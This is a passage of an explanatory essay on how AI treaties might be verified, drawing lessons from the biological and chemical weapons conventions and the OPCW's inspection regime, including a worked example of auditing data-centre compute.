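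Something similar happened with nuclear test bans. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban emphasized this possibility, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do. Daley offers no measurements for AI, so the loop is plausible but not yet demonstrated. It also assumes that the host cannot control what information leaves the building. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the equipment separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host check what the equipment has sent. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

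Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can spare states and companies from exposing their secrets. Engineers have started to test some of these tools. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips, so that a checker can repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures too. Amodo's pilot covers only one rack, far less than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and the firm has a commercial interest in the idea.

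Host countries sometimes benefit from inspections too. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

### Norms as the alternative

Klyman and Piliero would mostly give up on containing AI and concentrate on norms for responsible behaviour. They prefer precedents from biology, outer space and cyberspace to nuclear ones. They cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the ships, and the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They also suggest the BWC as a feasible model, mentioning tiers for risky laboratories and separate agencies to authorise and close them. The BWC contains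 neither of these provisions, which come from national biosafety systems that, unlike the BWC, have inspectors.

Enforcing norms also requires evidence that someone has broken them. Crews on both ships witness a near-collision at sea, but a training run may have no witnesses outside the company. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the hacking pledge, and their only evidence was their own intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend regulating behaviour where states cannot verify capabilities, but they concede that governments could then respond only after the damage. In an NTI report on biological weapons, contributors conclude that voluntary openness is necessary but not sufficient to discourage an arms race.

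Horowitz and Kahn reach a similar position without relying on biology. They reject the non-proliferation frame because AI is a general-purpose technology, is easy to copy and gains value gradually, while even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's standing. They prefer to build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They argue mainly against trying to stop AI from spreading, which is a different task from checking a limit that rivals have accepted. Standards bodies can also do verification, as ICAO has since 1999 by auditing its members' safety oversight.

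*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) discusses the use of AI to make such weapons, but its point about dual-use biology applies more widely. Brewing equipment can also produce biological agents, and officials once considered restricting breweries. Lewis also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to biological weapons. The allegation actually concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX, a chemical weapon. The episode shows the danger of judging a dual-use site from a distance and, if anything, strengthens the case for letting inspectors in.

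### What the BWC's missing inspectors prove

The BWC may lack verification because it was impossible in biology or because governments did not want it, so the treaty could be a warning about either technology or politics. The expert review of the early 1990s found some useful measures, which is evidence against impossibility. Chemistry is further evidence, because it has inspectors despite having the same ratings as biology on Vaynman and Volpe's scales.

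Wan and colleagues favour the political explanation. They scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements on a 100-point scale, using features such as how far inspectors can go and whether a state can refuse them. The BWC scored 18.82, while START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, scored 58.69. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. There were many exceptions, which the team attributes to the politics of each negotiation. However, the scores depend on weights that the team chose at a two-day event, and they don't show whether politics or technology explains the differences. START I was between two equal rivals and covered missiles that were easy to count, so either could explain its high score.

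Daley's reading seems the best supported. The protocol talks failed through ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and the nature of biotechnology made those disputes harder to settle. Governments were unwilling to accept the burdens and risks of the proposed inspections, which biology had increased. Large data centres are visible, which makes AI inspections less burdensome, but the range of secrets inside them adds to the risk.

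Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, cite the BWC as proof that rivals can agree even during a cold war. Rivals did sign it, but the Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the BWC as a warning. It compares the purpose, powers, governance and known violations of five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the BWC and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates export controls. It concludes that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification, because the BWC relied on states to report on themselves and missed the Soviet programme. Its other cases show that serious problems can occur even with inspectors. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA,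 exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the CWC, and Russia stopped inspections under New START.

Good verification tools would not make governments willing to use them. Lewis sees little interest in formal agreements now and thinks governments must first share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, agrees that the ability to verify is unlikely to change governments' minds by itself, but wants the engineering done in advance in case leaders become alarmed and have little time to act. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is a precedent, because negotiators built into it the work of an international group of scientists who had spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions.

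## The chemical weapons inspectorate as a middle case

Chemistry raises the same dual-use problem as biology, yet governments let international inspectors into their chemical plants. The CWC has 193 member states, and its inspectors regularly visit private companies. Thakur and Haru wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) that no treaty before or since had reached so far into private industry. An AI treaty would need a similar reach, because companies own most of the largest data centres.

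### How inspectors check a dual-use industry

Like the BWC, the CWC has a general purpose criterion. Article II (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*) treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying water but counts as a chemical weapon when used in a bomb.

Inspectors cannot check intentions at every factory, so the negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. These determine what governments must declare and where inspectors routinely go, but the ban is not limited to the chemicals on them.

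| Type of chemical | Example | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams in a research or medical laboratory | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in ink | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
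| Unlisted organic chemicals | Aspirin | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Some Schedule 2 chemicals have stricter limits than thiodiglycol, the lowest being one kilogram. According to the UK government's guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the declaration limit for every Schedule 2 chemical is a tenth of its inspection limit. The OPCW therefore knows about many sites that are too small for it to inspect.

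A factory might use 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ballpoint ink. The same chemical can also be used to make mustard gas. Each year the factory's government declares its address, its owner, the amount used and the purpose, along with a forecast for the following year. The OPCW can then send inspectors with 48 hours' notice, for up to four days. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces their instructions. They check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, that the quantities match the declaration, and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical. They follow it from the storage tanks through the pipes to the waste, take samples and read the records. If they find that only nine tonnes went into ink, the managers have to explain the other three.

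Inspectors also visit plants that make no listed chemical, since some could switch to making one. Software picks these sites partly at random. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. The limit is therefore eight visits a year for a country with 100 such sites and 20 for one with 1,000. As a result, any one site is least likely to be inspected in the countries with the largest industries.

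Guidance from the British energy ministry (DESNZ, 2016) describes routine inspections as a way to build confidence and deter cheating. These inspections are fairly rare. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026, with a verification budget of €33.2 million that year, and 241 for 2027. India (2025) pointed out that 241 a year was normal before the pandemic.

### Inspections on suspicion

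Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so no state has a veto. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, and must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their landing. Before they enter, they can watch the exits, search departing vehicles and take samples of air and soil around the perimeter.

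The host negotiates with inspectors over what they can see inside, under the rules of managed access. It may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present, so that a sample does not reveal a secret formula. It may also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of opening all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides has no prohibited purpose.

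The treaty's Confidentiality Annex covers how information from inspections is handled. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job. Their reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked at the site. The OPCW can punish an inspector who leaks a secret, but it does not have to compensate the company.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

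The chemical industry worried about costs, shutdowns and the loss of trade secrets. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) reports that negotiators consulted companies regularly, and that managed access and the Confidentiality Annex resulted from the companies' concerns. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference where governments and chemical firms discussed the treaty, and several countries held trial inspections at working plants.

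Companies also had reasons to support the CWC. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty bars members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997, partly to avoid losing that trade.

AI companies share some of these interests, and leading figures from the major developers asked for verification tools in July 2026. But the ban on chemical weapons didn't threaten a business that chemical companies cared about, because hardly anyone sells nerve gas. A treaty that capped large training runs would restrict the main business of the companies it inspected. A treaty that only required declarations would be closer to what the chemical companies accepted.

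### A worked example for AI

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations and allows inspections of runs above 10²⁶, copying the ten-to-one ratio between the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection and declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, would cross the declaration threshold in 29 days. A hundred thousand of the same chips would cross the inspection threshold in the same time.

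| Chemical treaty | AI treaty | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules of chemicals | Classes of model | Inspectors may have to judge what a model can do |
| Tonnes per year | Operations per training run | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Chemical plants | Data centres | One run can span several sites, and anyone can copy the result |
| Managed access | Inspectors see records of chip use, but not code or weights | Records may not reveal what the model is for |

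The government would declare the data centre's address, its chips, and the dates and size of each planned run. Inspectors would count the chips in randomly chosen racks and compare records of their use with the electricity bills. For example, suppose the site has 100,000 chips and the inspectors examine 30 days of work, or 72 million chip-hours. The company has declared training runs that used 50 million and has billed customers for another 15 million. The missing 7 million chip-hours come to about 10²⁵ operations, enough for a training run that the company should have declared.

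The inspectors could do this sum without reading any code, so the company could keep its code and weights hidden, just as a chemical plant covers its equipment. Repeating part of the declared work, as in Amodo's pilot, would serve the same purpose as the yes-or-no chemical test. A company could still cheat by inventing customers, so inspectors would also have to check some of the invoices.

The first difficulty is that a compute threshold would have to keep falling as training gets cheaper, whereas a lethal dose of sarin is the same today as in 1997. Governments could agree in advance on automatic reductions or let a technical body set the threshold. Either would be faster than renegotiating the treaty.

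Even with the right threshold, copying would be hard to detect, because a copied model leaves no gap in the inventory as a stolen drum of chemicals does. A challenge inspection would also come too late, because up to five days can pass between the first notice and access to the site. Guards at the gate can stop a lorry but not a model sent over the network, and an employee can delete records in minutes. Inspectors would need records that the company cannot alter, so the equipment that keeps them would have to be installed before anyone suspects a breach.

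Judging a model's abilities would be harder still. A laboratory can establish whether a sample contains sarin, but experts who tested a model might disagree about whether it was dangerous. A treaty based only on compute is cruder but avoids those arguments.

### Proposals that borrow from the OPCW

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" are more common than calls for an AI version of the OPCW. The most direct proposal to copy the OPCW is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, three participants in a research event that Uppsala University held in April 2026. The paper calls for a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how the OPCW involves industry.

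One study sorted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 by whether the member states, a new organisation or an existing one carries out the inspections. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with many members, international organisations provide the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. Hundreds of states would struggle to organise inspections of one another, and findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political.

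International inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send back data, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backup. That conclusion is reasonable, but the numbers support it only weakly. The sample is small, and the best examples come from the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organisation, whose work is well suited to sensors. Rivals also watch each other from a distance, but mostly with their own satellites. All ten clauses in the data that protect such surveillance from interference come from bilateral treaties.

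The organisation they propose would have three layers:

- A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with reports that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member asked.
- Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

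Automatic triggers would get around a weakness of the CWC, but they would also produce false alarms and could miss a site that supplies no data. The IAEA can request access on its own initiative, which is a precedent for inspections that don't require one state to accuse another, though officials still make the decision.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave aside whether the United States and China would accept such a treaty. They admit that AI is harder to inspect than sarin, which has no civilian use, although the difference is smaller for the Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that industry needs. They also expect trouble finding staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment makes staffing harder still. AI abilities also change every 6 to 24 months,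 whereas the CWC's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work.

### How well the OPCW has worked

The OPCW's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) puts the world's declared stockpile at 72,304 tonnes. Inspectors watched states destroy it, and the United States finished the last of it in July 2023, well after the treaty's original deadline of 2007. This would be hard to repeat with AI models, because nobody can confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a file, but inspectors could watch the destruction of chips.

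Syria is the worst failure. It joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But it kept some weapons and went on using them. AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) reports that an OPCW team of investigators blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks in March 2017. Until members created the team in 2018, the OPCW could say whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible.

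The inspectors had never accepted Syria's declaration as complete, and they were right. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, some of its chemical weapons experts began to talk. In August 2025 they told the OPCW about a site where inspectors found undeclared items the following January (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026 a team discovered a much larger cache, which included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) had reported the first destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014.

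The work in Syria is unfinished and short of money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has stopped funding efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons. As in Iraq, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they needed insiders and a change of government to find what was missing. Negotiators of an AI treaty might therefore want protections for whistleblowers as well as sensors.

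Members have been slow to add new weapons to the Schedules. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the Cold War, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Members then agreed to add these agents to Schedule 1, but the change took effect only on 7 June 2020, not in November 2018 as Standfield states. The general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal, but governments did not have to declare Novichok agents as Schedule 1 chemicals until 2020.

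The delay after Salisbury was 27 months. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, it would fall to about a fifth of its original level in that time. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its scientific advisers warn that future chemical threats may also fall outside the Schedules.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force. An accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources and being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states tend not to use such measures against a violator backed by a great power. The right to inspect may still deter some cheating, but an AI treaty that relied on it would depend on a tool that governments have been unwilling to use.

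### Enforcement, companies and time

In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) draws the gloomy lesson from Syria and Russia that inspectors can report a breach, but powerful governments decide what happens next. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected it from tougher measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Wasil noted that no official OPCW investigation had followed.

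Wasil still thinks inspectorates are worth having, because they provide information that governments can trust. An agreement between the United States and China would also depend less on the Security Council. If inspectors caught one side cheating, the other could stop complying and resume its own training runs. That threat works between rivals of similar strength, but it would do little for a smaller country that relied on the treaty for protection.

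Another objection is that the OPCW has no power over AI companies. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its model tests for outside review. Sofi wants the law to require developers to submit their tests for weapons-related risks to an expert body, and to create formal links between developers and the OPCW.

Members of the OPCW promise to pass laws that make chemical companies cooperate, since the OPCW does not command companies directly. Britain did so with its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996. An AI treaty could work the same way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes going further and leaving the inspection of companies to national regulators. An international organisation would certify each country's regulation, and members would refuse to import products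 that rely on AI from uncertified countries. This would keep foreign inspectors away from company secrets, but the United States and China would have to trust each other's regulators. The OPCW's approach would give each of them better evidence of whether the other was complying with a limit on AI.

The hardest objection to answer is that there may not be enough time. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a warning from the AI company Anthropic that earlier verification systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". Anthropic's example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the CWC was also slow. Its formal negotiations took more than a decade, and it entered into force four years after signature.

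Trager and colleagues suggest that a summit could set a six-month deadline for agreeing on the structure of an AI organisation, and that a small group of states could start without waiting for everyone. This target is not evidence that governments could agree that quickly, and it does not include time for writing the standards.

Inspections can begin quickly once governments agree. American and Soviet inspectors started work about seven months after their leaders signed the 1987 missile treaty. An OPCW team arrived in Syria within three weeks of a deal between the United States and Russia in September 2013, and by the end of October the OPCW had confirmed that Syria had put its declared production equipment out of use. But the OPCW had spent 16 years before that deal training inspectors and testing their methods, and nobody has yet built an equivalent inspectorate for AI.
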